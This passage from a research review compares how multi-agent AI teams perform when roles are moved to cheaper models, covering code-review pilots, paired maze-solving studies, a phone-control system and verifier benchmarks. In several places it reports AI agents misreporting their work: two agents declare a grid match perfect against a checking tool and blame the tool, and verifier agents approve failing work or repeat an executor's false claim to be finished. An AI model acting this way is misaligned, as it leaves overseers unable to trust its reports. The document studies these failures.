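Keywords for the contradiction appeared about six times as often when the document contained the error, and keywords for the security flaw nearly four times as often, so Sonnet's high scores on these two errors probably reflect real finds. The surveillance keywords distinguish poorly between the two documents, because reviewers of any employee health platform are likely to bring up privacy.

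Fukui doesn't say how many hits a team needed for the program to credit it with finding an error. If one was enough, the Sonnet teams would also have been credited with finding at least one error in every clean document. Their 125 out of 125 would then be weak evidence of Sonnet's ability, and the case for it would depend on the scores for the two technical errors.

The weakness matters more for Llama. In every round, the share of Llama teams that found at least one error equals the share that found the surveillance, so the whole decline from 89% to 11% comes from the category that the keywords measure least accurately. Some of the eight successes in the first round may have been only general remarks about privacy. If so, Llama was a poor reviewer from the start and the real decline was smaller.

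A lenient scoring program also makes the third round harder to understand. Sonnet's teams used about twenty of the surveillance keywords per run even when there was nothing to find. If the same word list and a low threshold applied to Llama, eight of the nine teams said almost nothing about privacy while reviewing a document about employees' health data. They may hardly have discussed the document. Distraction could explain this, but so could a software fault that kept the text from reaching the agents.

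Reading the 26 transcripts could settle much of this. Fukui had planned for people to evaluate the code reviews, but dropped the plan because Sonnet's near-perfect scores left no differences between conditions to assess.

The pilot figures also contain inconsistencies. Fukui's tables list the detection rate for the security flaw in the first Llama round as 11% (one team out of nine), but the text of the results section gives it as 0% in all rounds. One in three human reviewers noticed the security flaw, but a later table lists the rate as about 10%. Neither inconsistency changes the overall findings, though in a round of nine runs, one misrecorded team moves a rate by 11 points.

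### The experiment on hidden orchestrators

Fukui did the Llama runs to decide which models to include in a larger experiment, and then used only Sonnet because Llama did so badly at the review.

The larger experiment tested what happens when agents do not know that another agent is coordinating them. Some teams had a visible leader, some had a hidden orchestrator whose summaries reached the others as policy updates, and some had no one in charge. In 150 runs, the teams discussed a scenario in which a facility's management system put them under growing pressure to take part in abusive acts. Fukui measured their "dissociation" with an index:

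> dissociation = z(share of private notes) + z(protective words) − z(sexual words)

Here z is the number of standard deviations a run lies above or below the average. Among teams with lengthy ethical instructions, the index averaged 0.65 with a hidden orchestrator and −0.34 with a visible leader. The hidden orchestrators made 44% of their contributions as private notes, compared with 11% for the other agents in their teams.

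Fukui interprets this as a distortion of the agents' internal states that tests of their output would miss, since the Sonnet teams reviewed code almost perfectly under every arrangement. But the index counts words and notes, and Fukui says the study's most significant measurement limitation is that no humans checked what those counts measure. A simpler explanation for the private notes is that the hidden orchestrator was told in its instructions that the other agents could not directly see its statements, so it had little reason to address them.

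The code review could not show whether a hidden orchestrator harms a team's work, because the task was too easy for Sonnet. Fukui suspects that Sonnet's ability masks a weakness in the arrangement and that a slightly less capable model might fail suddenly, as Llama did. A harder document, or a model that finds perhaps half the errors, would test this.

### Evidence from other models

Fukui also writes that earlier work found similar problems in GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. By Fukui's account, Llama and GPT-4o mini lost either reading fidelity or the ability to write private notes when they worked in groups, and only Sonnet 4.5 kept both.

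The study cited for this is *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026), in which groups of ten agents played residents of a facility where an authority figure subjected them to increasing coercion. In one condition, private notes made up only 0.8% of GPT-4o mini's utterances, compared with 5.9% for Llama and 20.5% for Qwen3, a model from Alibaba. These figures support the part of the claim about private notes. The agents had no document to read, so the study doesn't measure how well GPT-4o mini reads. It also can't show that only Sonnet kept both abilities, because Fukui left Claude models out of the comparison after using Claude to help with the analysis and the writing.

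A third study, *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (Fukui, 2026), did include Sonnet 4.5, alongside Llama, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3. It also used group discussions under social pressure and counted keywords. In English, Sonnet groups referred to other agents by name or circumstance an average of 265 times per run, compared with 72 for Llama groups. If attention to colleagues were enough to spoil a code review, Sonnet would seem to be at greater risk than Llama. This is only weak evidence against Fukui's explanation that attention to colleagues crowds out reading, because the task was different.

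Fukui also found that part of Sonnet's lead came from its longer outputs. In English, Qwen3 referred to other agents slightly more often per 1,000 characters than Sonnet did. Output length could also affect the code-review scores, which are based on keyword matches and are not adjusted for length, because a model that writes more has more chances to use the right word.

Nobody seems to have repeated the Llama pilots so far, either with the same model or with a newer one.

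### What a company could take from the pilots

The pilots do support running a replacement model in its team before relying on it. Fukui did so, saw within very few runs that Llama was failing, and kept it out of the main experiment. If a reviewer finds an error in 1 of 9 attempts, even the top of the confidence interval for its success rate is below half, which is enough to reject it. The very large tests described in the previous section are needed only to detect small changes in the rate of harm.

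The pilots do not show that a team was necessary for the test. A single Llama agent might have failed on the same document, and a company could have found that out for less money by testing the agent alone.

The 26 runs also don't show how often cheaper models fail in this way, because they are repeated trials of a single swap, with one model reviewing one document. That swap was extreme, since it changed all five roles at once, and both models date from before 2026. A company considering a swap today could not use the 11% to estimate the added probability of harm, and would have to measure that in its own pipeline.

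## Thirty-two models solving mazes alone and in pairs

The Llama pilots could not show whether the team caused the failure, because Fukui reported no result for Llama working alone. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Swiss university EPFL and Microsoft Research, tested 32 models, including Llama 3.3 70B, both alone and in pairs on a different task. Each model attempted small mazes alone and then with a copy of itself. Nearly all the models did worse with a copy. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that could solve the mazes alone, completed only 1% of them in a pair.

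### One maze, three conditions

In the full-map condition, one agent sees the whole maze and proposes a route. In the split-map condition, one agent gets two maps that each hide about half the squares but together show the whole maze. In the pair condition, two copies of the model each get one of these maps and have to talk to each other. If a model does worse with the split map than with the full one, it has trouble combining information. If it does even worse in a pair, the likely cause is having to work with another agent, since the pair has the same information.

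Here is a smaller, invented example. @ is the start, * is the goal, a dot is an open square, # is a wall and ? is a hidden square.

```
Full map      First agent   Second agent
@ . . #       @ . ? #       @ ? . ?
# # . .       ? # ? .       # ? . ?
. . # .       . ? # ?       ? . ? .
. # . *       ? # ? *       . ? . *
```

The pair moves one square at a time, and a move counts only when both agents agree to it, so either agent can block a bad move. Davidson and colleagues gave the agents a phrase to use when they finished but no format for anything else, so the agents had to work out how to describe the maze.

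The main experiments used 6×6 mazes in which about 30% of the squares were walls and the shortest route usually took seven to nine steps. Each model did about 100 runs per condition, and a pair had at most 50 turns. GPT-4.1 extracted the route from each transcript, and a program then checked it against the maze. The program tried many ways of numbering the squares so that an unusual notation would not count as a mistake.

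The main score measures how far the agents got:

> score = (a − b) / a

Here a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and b is the distance from the last valid position to the goal. If the shortest route has 8 steps and the pair stops 2 steps from the goal, the score is (8 − 2) / 8 = 0.75. Agents that reach the goal score 1, and agents that end up farther from the goal than they started get a negative score.

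For work that has to be finished, the share of mazes completed matters more than the average score. GPT-4.1 mini's pairs averaged 0.39, equivalent to getting about three steps along an eight-step route, but they almost never reached the goal.

### How the models did with copies of themselves

With the full map, about half the models came close to a perfect score. About a third did significantly worse with the split map. The table shows how 13 of the models did when working in pairs.

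| Model | Distilled | Average score in a pair | Mazes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok-3-mini | Reportedly not | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | No | 0.88 | 66% |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | 0.86 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | No | 0.85 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 0.84 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 0.76 | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No | 0.48 | 23% |
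| Grok-3 | No | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 0.39 | 1% |
| GPT-5-nano | Yes | 0.38 | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Yes | 0.36 | 4% |

The completion rates have a margin of error of at most nine percentage points. A few scores are too low because of the checking software. GPT-5's failures came from a notation that the software did not recognise. Claude Sonnet 4's agents sometimes split up to explore the maze, which the software also counted as failure.

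Davidson and colleagues write that distilled models seem to suffer most, and point to the large drops from GPT-5 to GPT-5-nano and from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Flash-Lite. The three lowest models in the table are all distilled. But GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also distilled, completed about two thirds of their mazes, while Grok-3, which is not distilled, completed 13%. Distilled models are also smaller, and the study doesn't compare distilled and ordinary models of the same size, so it doesn't show whether distillation itself is the cause.

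Size alone does not determine the result either. Grok-3-mini, which its developer xAI reportedly trained as a small model from the start, did far better than the larger Grok-3, possibly because it reasons before it answers. Reasoning models generally did better in pairs. A company choosing a replacement could not have predicted these results from knowing a model's size or that it was distilled.

A harder solo test might have given some warning. Half the models scored near the top of the scale on full 6×6 maps, so those scores did not distinguish them. On larger split maps most models did much worse, but GPT-5 and o3 still did very well on 12×12 mazes, and both were among the best in pairs. Some of the apparent weakness at teamwork may come from weakness at solving mazes that the easy solo test did not reveal.

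The solo and pair conditions also differed in how agents committed to moves. A solo agent planned a whole route and had a chance to revise it. A pair committed to each move as soon as both agents agreed, and a single step into a wall ended the game. A solo agent that had to commit to one move at a time would have been a closer comparison.

Long conversations probably don't explain why teamwork broke down in the mazes. Most dialogues ended within 20 to 40 messages, with median message lengths under 100 tokens, and pairs rarely failed by running out of turns. These exchanges were a few thousand tokens at most, far shorter than the discussions Fukui's code-review teams could have.

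### Two names for the same square

The most instructive failures are failures of grounding, the linguists' term for how people in a conversation make sure they understand each other's words in the same way. In the mazes, the agents have to agree on how to name a square. In the conference version of the paper, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) include an exchange in which two Grok-3 agents never agree on how to do this.

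Their maze started like the one in the small example, with an open square to the right and a wall below. The first agent gave positions as row and then column, without saying so, and proposed moving right, to (1,2). The second agent put the column first, so it took (1,2) to be the square below the start. It objected that (1,2) was a wall and suggested going down instead. The first agent could see that the square to the right was open, but it agreed, so the pair rejected a safe move and chose to walk into a wall. The first agent had also misread its map earlier, when it reported the square below as open although its map hid that square.

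The opening messages of stronger and weaker models differ in ways that make this more or less likely. In one run, o3 began by listing every square on its map with its coordinates, stated that row 0, column 0 was the top left corner, and asked about two hidden squares. GPT-4.1 mini mentioned the squares next to the start and asked what its partner could see there, but didn't propose a way to name positions. Many small models never shared their maps and explored one square at a time. The prompt may have encouraged this by telling the agents that the game was timed and that they should hurry.

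To measure grounding, Davidson and colleagues had language models label transcripts from 53 pairings. Each agent could earn one point for establishing the start and goal, one for sharing its map, and one for combining the two maps. The pair could earn up to two more for combining the maps early. The total, divided by eight, gives a grounding score from 0 to 1. Across the 53 pairings, this score had a correlation of 0.69 with how far the agents got.

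Grounding also seems to make planning worthwhile. Pairs that planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75, while other pairs averaged 0.47. In a statistical model that controlled for the models' strength and the maze's difficulty, planning ahead was associated with no measurable difference when the grounding score was zero and an extra 0.24 when it was perfect. These are correlations, so some other quality of good models could produce both the grounding and the success.

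A related problem is that agents give in too easily. Weaker models that opened a conversation got into fewer disagreements than medium ones, though the evidence is borderline. Grok-3-mini did well partly because it didn't give in. When a Gemini agent wrongly insisted that a square was a wall, Grok-3-mini pointed out that the map Gemini had shared showed the square as open, and Gemini admitted the mistake. A company that puts a more compliant model in a checking role may see fewer disputes and take that as a good sign.

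Agents can also agree against the evidence. In one cooperative puzzle in *PARLEY* (2026), two agents had to make their grids match, and a checking tool reported one remaining difference. Both agents declared the match perfect and blamed the tool. An automatic check would have prevented this only if the harness had blocked them from finishing.

Poor grounding can be hard to spot from the wording of a conversation. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) compared how people and AI agents play a game in which one player describes an object and the other identifies it. The agents used nearly the same words, but the overlap was just as high between agents with no shared history. They also succeeded at the game, so models do not always need to negotiate names. Negotiating names probably matters most when a label like (1,2) can mean two different things.

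### Pairing a strong model with a weak one

A company that swaps one model usually ends up with a mixed team. Davidson and colleagues tested many mixed pairs, running each pairing at least 50 times in each speaking order. The table shows the share of mazes completed, with margins of error of up to 14 percentage points for the mixed pairs.

| Strong and weak model | Two strong | Strong model opens | Weak model opens | Two weak |
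|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano | 97% | 65% | 51% | 5% |
| Grok-3-mini and GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 63% | 18% | 1% |
| o3 and GPT-4.1 mini | 66% | 52% | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Haiku 3.5 | 72% | 29% | 20% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 74% | 34% | 36% | 4% |

Replacing one of two GPT-5 agents with GPT-5-nano lowers the completion rate by 32 points if GPT-5 still starts the conversation, and by 46 if GPT-5-nano does. Replacing both lowers it by 92. A test with the cheap model in every role, like the Llama pilots, would therefore greatly overstate the harm from a single swap, while GPT-5-nano's solo score would understate it.

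In all five pairings, the team did worse than two strong agents, even though the strong partner could veto every bad move. The veto helps only if the strong partner recognises the mistake, which is difficult when half the map is hidden and the other agent's descriptions are unclear.

Which model speaks first can make a large difference. When o3 was paired with GPT-4.1 mini, the average score was 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did. This seems to be partly because the second model imitates the first. In one run, GPT-4.1 mini began by suggesting a move to the right, and o3 followed its lead, discussing the next few squares without ever laying out its map. The order made no clear difference in the Claude and Gemini pairings.

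Some results went against the general pattern. Replacing one of two Grok-3 agents with the smaller Grok-3-mini raised the completion rate from 13% to between 57% and 67%, depending on which model opened. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did better when its opening partner was Gemini 2.5 Flash (53%) than when it was the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro (34%), although the margins of error just overlap. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote very short messages, which another copy of Pro could work with but a weaker model apparently could not. Upgrading one model can therefore hurt a team whose other members depended on the old model's fuller explanations.

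### Relay inference

The effect of speaking order led Davidson and colleagues to propose a cheaper way to use a strong model, which they call relay inference. A strong model opens the conversation with a weak one, and after 2, 4, 6 or 8 turns a second copy of the weak model takes the strong model's place. They tested this with o3 as the strong model and GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the weak ones, using at least 100 runs per handover point.

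When the handover comes after two turns, o3 has written only one message, but that message substantially improved the results of both weak models. o3 had seen only its own half of the maze, so it could not have given away the full route. Its message set out a map and a coordinate system, and the weak models then followed that system.

The reverse order worked less well. When two weak agents started and o3 later replaced one of them, o3 had trouble getting the pair to solve the maze if the weak agents had already exchanged more than about four messages. By then the conversation may contain false claims about the maze and a confusing way of naming squares, and o3 has to work from it. Systems that start every task on a cheap model and bring in an expensive one when something goes wrong may have the same problem.

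In a commercial pipeline, the lesson would be to spend on the agent that writes the assignment. This matches Uber's default for sub-agents and is affordable where the orchestrator accounts for little of the cost, as in the specification check. But the two agents in a maze are equals with no orchestrator, so the experiment can't measure how much a good assignment helps a cheap sub-agent that works alone and reports back.

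The naming problem may also be smaller in commercial pipelines. File paths and page numbers mean the same thing to every agent, and a required message format could easily set the order of coordinates. Davidson and colleagues instead expect the gap to be wider in complex work. Their example is a group of coding agents that each see only some of the files and have to agree on folder structure, package versions and conventions. A fixed format settles only the disagreements its designer foresaw, so either view could be right depending on the job.

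The maze experiments tested only capability, since nobody tried to mislead the agents or asked them for anything harmful. But the Grok-3 agent dropped a correct reading of its own map because its partner contradicted it, so it would presumably be easy to mislead on purpose.

### Newer models and other tasks

All 32 models date from 2025 or earlier, and most have since been replaced. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same kind of maze. GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it had the full map. When two copies with half-maps passed each other their full responses, the success rate was close to zero. The agents had only a few rounds of messages, so the paired result is not directly comparable with the earlier ones, but it shows that a small 2026 model can still do well alone and fail in a pair.

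Shi and colleagues got better results by having the agents exchange only the probability that each direction was correct, after a small program had corrected the probabilities for each model's usual errors. The correction at least doubled the success rate. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule worked about as well. Whenever the model favoured up or left, the rule replaced its answer with equal probabilities for down and right. In these mazes the correct move is down or right 97% of the time.

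Other tasks show similar losses. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 32 puzzles, again with the information either complete or split between two agents. The weakest models succeeded about half as often in pairs as alone, and the strongest models had smaller losses. Losses were largest on spatial tasks such as finding paths, so mazes may overstate the problem for other kinds of work.

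Pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.87 and pairs of GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.35. Mixed pairs of the two averaged 0.73, well above the midpoint of 0.61, and it made no difference which model opened. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 nano did slightly better together when GPT-4.1 nano opened (0.76 against 0.71), so the advice to let the stronger model start does not always hold.

Sun and colleagues also recovered about 38% (±14 points) of the loss by adding four instructions to the prompt. The agents had to base their claims on the information they had, ask each other for missing facts, combine both views before deciding, and work through the answer again before accepting it. A company could try this before paying for a stronger model.

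In software work, *CooperBench* (2026) had coding agents add two features, either alone or in pairs with one feature each. Every model did worse in pairs. In a further test, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Solo scores still have some value as a guide to teams. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* examined 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures and found that the single-agent score was the best predictor of whether adding agents would help or hurt. Above a certain solo score, extra agents were unlikely to improve the result. This helps a company decide whether to use a team, which is a different decision from choosing the model for one role in it.

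Better solo performance was also associated with better teamwork in *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026), where four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, shared a maze with a human partner. The models that were reliable alone involved the person in about 80% of their first decisions when the person had the shorter route, and almost never when the person had no advantage. Command R, which was much weaker alone, did not distinguish between the two cases. The paper's solo test used a fully visible map, much like the full-map condition in which GPT-4.1 mini had shown no problems.

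## Moving roles to a cheaper model in a phone-control system

The two agents in a maze had the same job, so those experiments could not show whether some roles need a strong model more than others. Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, studied this in mobile-use, an open-source system from the company Minitap that operates Android phones. With a frontier model in every role, the system completed 79% of its tasks. It did just as well when every agent except the one that decides what to do next used a small, cheap model. When that agent also used the cheap model, the success rate fell to 10%.

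### How mobile-use divides the work

Five agents share the main job. The table lists them with the models that Minitap uses by default.

| Agent | Job | Default model |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Splits the user's goal into subgoals | Llama 4 Scout |
| Contextor | Captures the screen before each decision | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Cortex | Decides the next actions | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
| Executor | Turns those decisions into exact commands | Llama 3.3 70B |
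| Orchestrator | Tracks the subgoals and asks for a new plan when one fails | GPT-OSS 120B |

Suppose a user asks the system to add a dentist's appointment to the calendar. The Planner might list three subgoals: open the calendar, fill in the form and save it. The Contextor supplies a screenshot and a list of the buttons and text fields on the screen. The Cortex uses these to choose an action, the Executor writes the matching command, and ordinary software runs it. Then the Contextor captures the screen again and the cycle repeats. The Orchestrator reviews each subgoal that the Cortex marks as complete and, despite its name, does not delegate work.

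Before the task ends, a goal verifier compares the user's request with fresh evidence from the phone, and it can send the work back at most twice. The verifier runs on the same model as the Cortex.

We can learn little about cheap models from the Contextor, because it rarely uses its model. Software captures the screen, and the Contextor calls its model only when the user has locked the system to one app and the phone has left that app.

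### Four ways to assign the models

The tasks come from AndroidWorld, a benchmark that uses a program to inspect the phone afterwards and check whether the task succeeded. Favreau and colleagues ran each configuration twice on all 90 tasks that work on their cloud-hosted emulated phones. Their frontier model was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and their budget model was Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model that can read images. Qwen3-VL-8B costs an eighth as much as Gemini per input token and a sixteenth as much per output token.

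| Cortex | Other agents | Success rate (95% interval) | Cost per task | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | 78.9% (70.6–86.7%) | $1.26 | $1.60 |
| Gemini | Qwen | 79.4% (71.1–87.2%) | $1.12 | $1.41 |
| Gemini | Default mix | 79.4% (71.1–87.2%) | $1.32 | $1.66 |
| Qwen | Default mix | 10.0% (4.4–16.1%) | $0.32 | $3.20 |

In the second row, a very small model filled most of the roles with no measurable loss, which is good news for a company that wants to save money. The success rate was 0.6 points higher than with Gemini in every role, with a confidence interval from 6.1 points lower to 7.2 points higher.

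The other agents still made a large difference on these tasks, even though running them on a frontier model added nothing measurable. When Favreau and colleagues gave the whole job to a single Gemini agent and kept nearly all the system's other mechanisms, it completed 53.3% of the tasks, 26 percentage points fewer than the default mix. On a second benchmark of short, single-screen tasks, dividing the work among agents brought no significant gain.

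The study switched all the helpers to Qwen at once instead of one by one, so a small loss in one role could have offset a small gain in another. For the last row, it changed the Cortex in a system that already had the default mix of cheap helpers. It did not test a cheap Cortex with frontier helpers.

The last row also moves both the Cortex and the goal verifier to Qwen at once. Bad decisions probably explain most of the collapse. Removing the goal verifier from the default system lowered success by only 3.3 points, and the interval for that change includes zero. However, a verifier that wrongly rejects finished work could do more damage than having no verifier.

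### Cost per success

The last column of the table divides the cost of a task by the success rate:

> cost per success = cost per task / success rate

With Qwen as the Cortex, each success costs $0.32 / 0.10 = $3.20, twice as much as with Gemini in every role. Even at the top of the confidence interval, a success rate of 16.1%, each success would cost $1.99. A company that looked only at its bill would see spending per task fall by three quarters and might think the swap had worked.

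These failures would at least be easy to notice, because runs with Qwen as the Cortex took an average of 23 minutes of phone time, compared with about 8 minutes when only the helpers used Qwen. The limit was 30 minutes, so many of the failed runs probably reached or nearly reached it.

The harmless swap saved much less than you would expect from the price lists. Moving all the helpers to Qwen cut the cost by only 14 cents, or 11%, because the Cortex accounts for most of the spending. Minitap's default mix of cheap helpers cost 6 cents more than using Gemini for everything. This may be because Llama 3.3 70B, the default Executor, costs more than a third as much per input token as Gemini, so any extra work caused by the cheaper helpers could more easily outweigh the savings. The costs come without margins of error, so differences of a few cents may be due to chance.

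A saving of 14 cents also offsets few extra failures. If the swap actually lowered the success rate by 6.1 points, the worst case in the interval, it would be worthwhile only if a failed task cost the company less than about $2.30. Favreau and colleagues set a looser standard. They accepted the downgrade because its success rate lay within the confidence interval for the system with Gemini in every role, so any rate above 70.6% would have passed.

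### What the study leaves open about the Cortex

The drop to 10% came with Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model. Two models of about the same size that were trained to control phones do far better on AndroidWorld without any helpers. The public leaderboard that Favreau and colleagues cite lists MAI-UI 8B at 70.7% and AutoGLM-Mobile, with 9 billion parameters, at 80.2%. These are the developers' own figures for all 116 tasks, so they are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a small specialised model could fill the Cortex role. The study did not try one, nor did it try a mid-priced general model, which a company would be more likely to consider than an 8-billion-parameter model.

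Most of the researchers work at Minitap. They used AndroidWorld's official scoring code. They have since improved the system, which completed 98% of tasks in new tests with the same default models, but they did not repeat the model swaps on the improved version. Its stricter checks might compensate for a weak Cortex, or the Cortex might be unable to use them.

The success rates also don't show whether the cheap helpers are easier to mislead than Gemini.

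### Which role needs the stronger model in other teams

In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026), Jiang, Cheng and colleagues changed one role at a time. They tested a planner and an executor with every combination of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and a larger one, Qwen3.5-27B. The table shows the share of tasks each pair got right on two benchmarks.

| Planner and executor | Clinical records (MedAgentBench) | Financial documents (FinanceBench) |
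|---|---|---|
| Small and small | 60.0% | 28.7% |
| Large and small | 88.0% | 20.0% |
| Small and large | 62.0% | 60.0% |
| Large and large | 92.0% | 57.3% |

To measure how much a role matters, Jiang and colleagues averaged the gain from upgrading it when the other role had the small model and when it had the large one. For the planner on clinical records:

> ½ × [(88.0 − 60.0) + (92.0 − 62.0)] = 29.0 points

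The same calculation gives 3.0 points for the executor. On financial documents the order reverses, with a gain of 34.3 points for the executor and a loss of 5.7 for the planner. A company that moved its planner to the small model would lose about 30 points on the first kind of work and possibly nothing on financial documents.

Teams that mixed models often beat teams that used one model in every role. On competition mathematics, Claude Opus 4.6 planning for Qwen3.5-27B scored 80.6% at 11 cents a task, while Opus in both roles scored 80.2% at $1.28. On a coding benchmark, GPT-5.4 planning for MiniMax-M2.7, a cheaper model, solved 76.2% of the problems. GPT-5.4 in both roles solved 68.2%, and the first pair solved only 48.1% with the roles reversed. Chance may explain part of these advantages. Four of the models, including Opus and GPT-5.4, formed twelve mixed teams with one another and only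 four single-model teams, so a mixed team would often rank first by chance alone.

The executor in these teams cost a median of six times as much per task as the planner, because it reads the results of all the tool calls. Using a cheap executor therefore saves a lot of money where it is good enough, as in the mathematics test. In mobile-use, however, most of the money went on the one role that the cheap model could not fill.

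*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a pattern closer to Minitap's in a team of agents that answers questions by searching for documents. One agent decides whether the team needs more evidence, a second searches, and a third writes the answer. The paper calls the first agent a verifier, but it directs the work much as the Cortex does. With a 7-billion-parameter model directing and 3-billion-parameter models in the other two roles, the team did almost as well as with the larger model in all three roles, and cost 41.8% less. However, the researchers had trained the three agents together for this task, so a company that only swaps a model can't assume it will get the same result.

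The agent a team most depends on is not always the one that most needs an expensive model. In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured agents' importance in two ways, by removing an agent and by replacing its model, GPT-5.4, with the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. They scored the results from 0, where one agent accounts for the whole effect, to 1, where all agents matter equally. For teams with a central orchestrator on a planning task in the game Minecraft, removal scored 0.58, with importance concentrated in a few roles, while replacement scored 0.93, with importance spread almost evenly. In teams without an orchestrator, where every agent talks to every other, replacement gave the more concentrated result (0.47, against 0.71 for removal).

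Lu and colleagues also point out that whether a role can be downgraded depends on the replacement model. A role that works well with GPT-OSS-120B might fail with an 8-billion-parameter model, so a company would need to repeat the test for each model it considers.

Some systems let the orchestrator pick a model for each piece of work instead of using a fixed assignment. In *AOrchestra* (2026), Ruan, Xu and colleagues repeatedly revised the orchestrator's instructions based on its past results and costs. The average cost fell by 18.5%, and the score on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, rose by about 3 points.

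### Verifiers that approve failing work

The Minitap results can't show what happens when only the verifier gets a cheaper model, because the goal verifier in mobile-use always shared the Cortex's model. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on verifiers. It uses access controls to separate three roles, mostly on software and data tasks. The planner reads the full requirements but can't edit anything. The executor does the work from a short brief. The verifier reads the requirements and the executor's evidence, then approves or rejects the result. A separate grading program checks whether the work is correct.

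Three fairly cheap models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, filled the roles in all 27 possible combinations. When the grading program rejected a piece of work and the verifier gave a verdict, the verifier approved the work 49.4% of the time (95% interval: 45.9% to 52.9%). The rate was 36% with GPT-5.4 Mini as verifier, 60% with Haiku and 77% with Gemini 3 Flash. Rejections of correct work were much rarer, at no more than 19% for any model. By these figures, a company that switched its verifier from GPT-5.4 Mini to Gemini 3 Flash would approve about twice as much failing work, and users might notice only that the system sent less work back.

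The verifier returned no verdict in 942 other cases, and how the harness handles these can matter as much as the choice of model. The share of failing work that gets through drops to 22.3% if the harness treats a missing verdict as a rejection, and rises to roughly 77% if it treats one as an approval.

Kim and colleagues examined 384 of the mistaken approvals. Haiku most often approved work without looking at the executor's evidence, and Gemini most often repeated the executor's claim to have finished. In a separate experiment with Gemini 3 Flash in every role, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points. On easier tasks, verifiers sometimes interfered with work that would otherwise have passed.

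A more expensive verifier may not solve this. In a small pilot with people in all three roles, the verifiers approved all 11 of their teams' submissions, although the work met only 60% of the grading program's checks on average. Kim and colleagues did not include a top-tier model in the 27 combinations, so their results don't show how much one would help.

Jiang and colleagues did vary the verifier's strength, in teams that solve problems with a wide range of software tools. Their verifier reviews the plan before the executor starts, so it is not the last check. MiniMax-M2.7 was the executor throughout.

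| Planner | No verifier | GLM-5.1 as verifier | GPT-5.4 as verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 69.9% | 74.5% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.4% | 75.3% | 80.4% |

GPT-5.4 was both the better planner and the better verifier. As the verifier, it raised GLM's score by 14 points, while GLM as the verifier lowered GPT-5.4's score by 5. A company that switches its verifier to a model weaker than its planner could pay for reviews that make the work worse.

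Cost per success can also be misleading when a verifier approves failed work. In TeamBench, the team that used GPT-5.4 Mini in every role succeeded in 14 of 75 runs for a total of $2.09, or 15 cents per success. The team that used Haiku in every role succeeded in 17 runs for $39.58, or $2.33 per success. But the cheaper team also failed 61 times, and a failure that the verifier approves can cost far more than the tokens did.

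### Why some roles can take a weaker model

These results suggest a rule, although none of the studies tested it directly. A weaker model can fill a role if the rest of the system can detect and correct its mistakes, but a role that makes the main decisions or does the final check needs a strong model.

Mobile-use fits this rule. If the Executor taps the wrong button, the next screenshot shows the wrong screen, and a capable Cortex can go back. If a plan doesn't work, the Orchestrator can request a new one. But if the Cortex misreads the screen, the Executor acts on the misreading, and the Cortex is also the main component that could detect the error. The TeamBench verifiers fit too, because no later step can catch a mistaken approval.

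Under this rule, a role's name is a poor guide to the model it needs. The security sub-agent in the specification check would keep the stronger model, as it would under Mane's rule, even though it is a subordinate worker much like the Executor. This is because a wrong tap changes the screen, whereas a flaw the sub-agent overlooks doesn't appear in its report.

Several results don't fit the rule well. In Feng and colleagues' multi-agent search system, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the final answer and no other agent checked it, yet performance barely dropped. This may be because the agents were trained together.

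The coding results from Jiang and colleagues are harder to explain. With GLM-5.1 as the executor, the system solved 72% of the problems when GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, wrote the plans, but only 32% when the much more capable Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them. All the scores with GLM as executor are multiples of 4%, which suggests the test had only about 25 problems, but even then a 40-point gap is unlikely to be chance. If the planner matters because it makes the decisions, Claude's plans should have led to better results. How well two models work together seems to matter as well as how strong each one is. In the mazes, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's terse messages confused a weaker partner.

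Minitap's tests also give reason to doubt that its checks make cheap helpers safe. Favreau and colleagues removed the loop detector, the comparison of typed text with intended text, and the goal verifier in separate tests, and none of the removals changed the success rate significantly. The tests used the default mix, in which the helpers already ran on cheap models, so the rate should have fallen if these checks were what made those models safe. The text comparison found 14 mismatches in 387 checks, and only 2 of the 14 led to a correct second attempt. However, the Cortex still received a new screenshot before every decision, which may have been enough to catch most mistakes.

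A simpler explanation is that the helpers in mobile-use have easy jobs. Almost any current model may be able to turn "tap Save" into a command, whether or not another agent could correct its mistakes. The two explanations would lead a company to different choices when a job is difficult but its mistakes are easy to spot, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. An experimenter could tell the explanations apart by planting the same number of errors in each role's output and counting how many reach the final result.

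## Strong coding agents that read files through cheaper sub-agents

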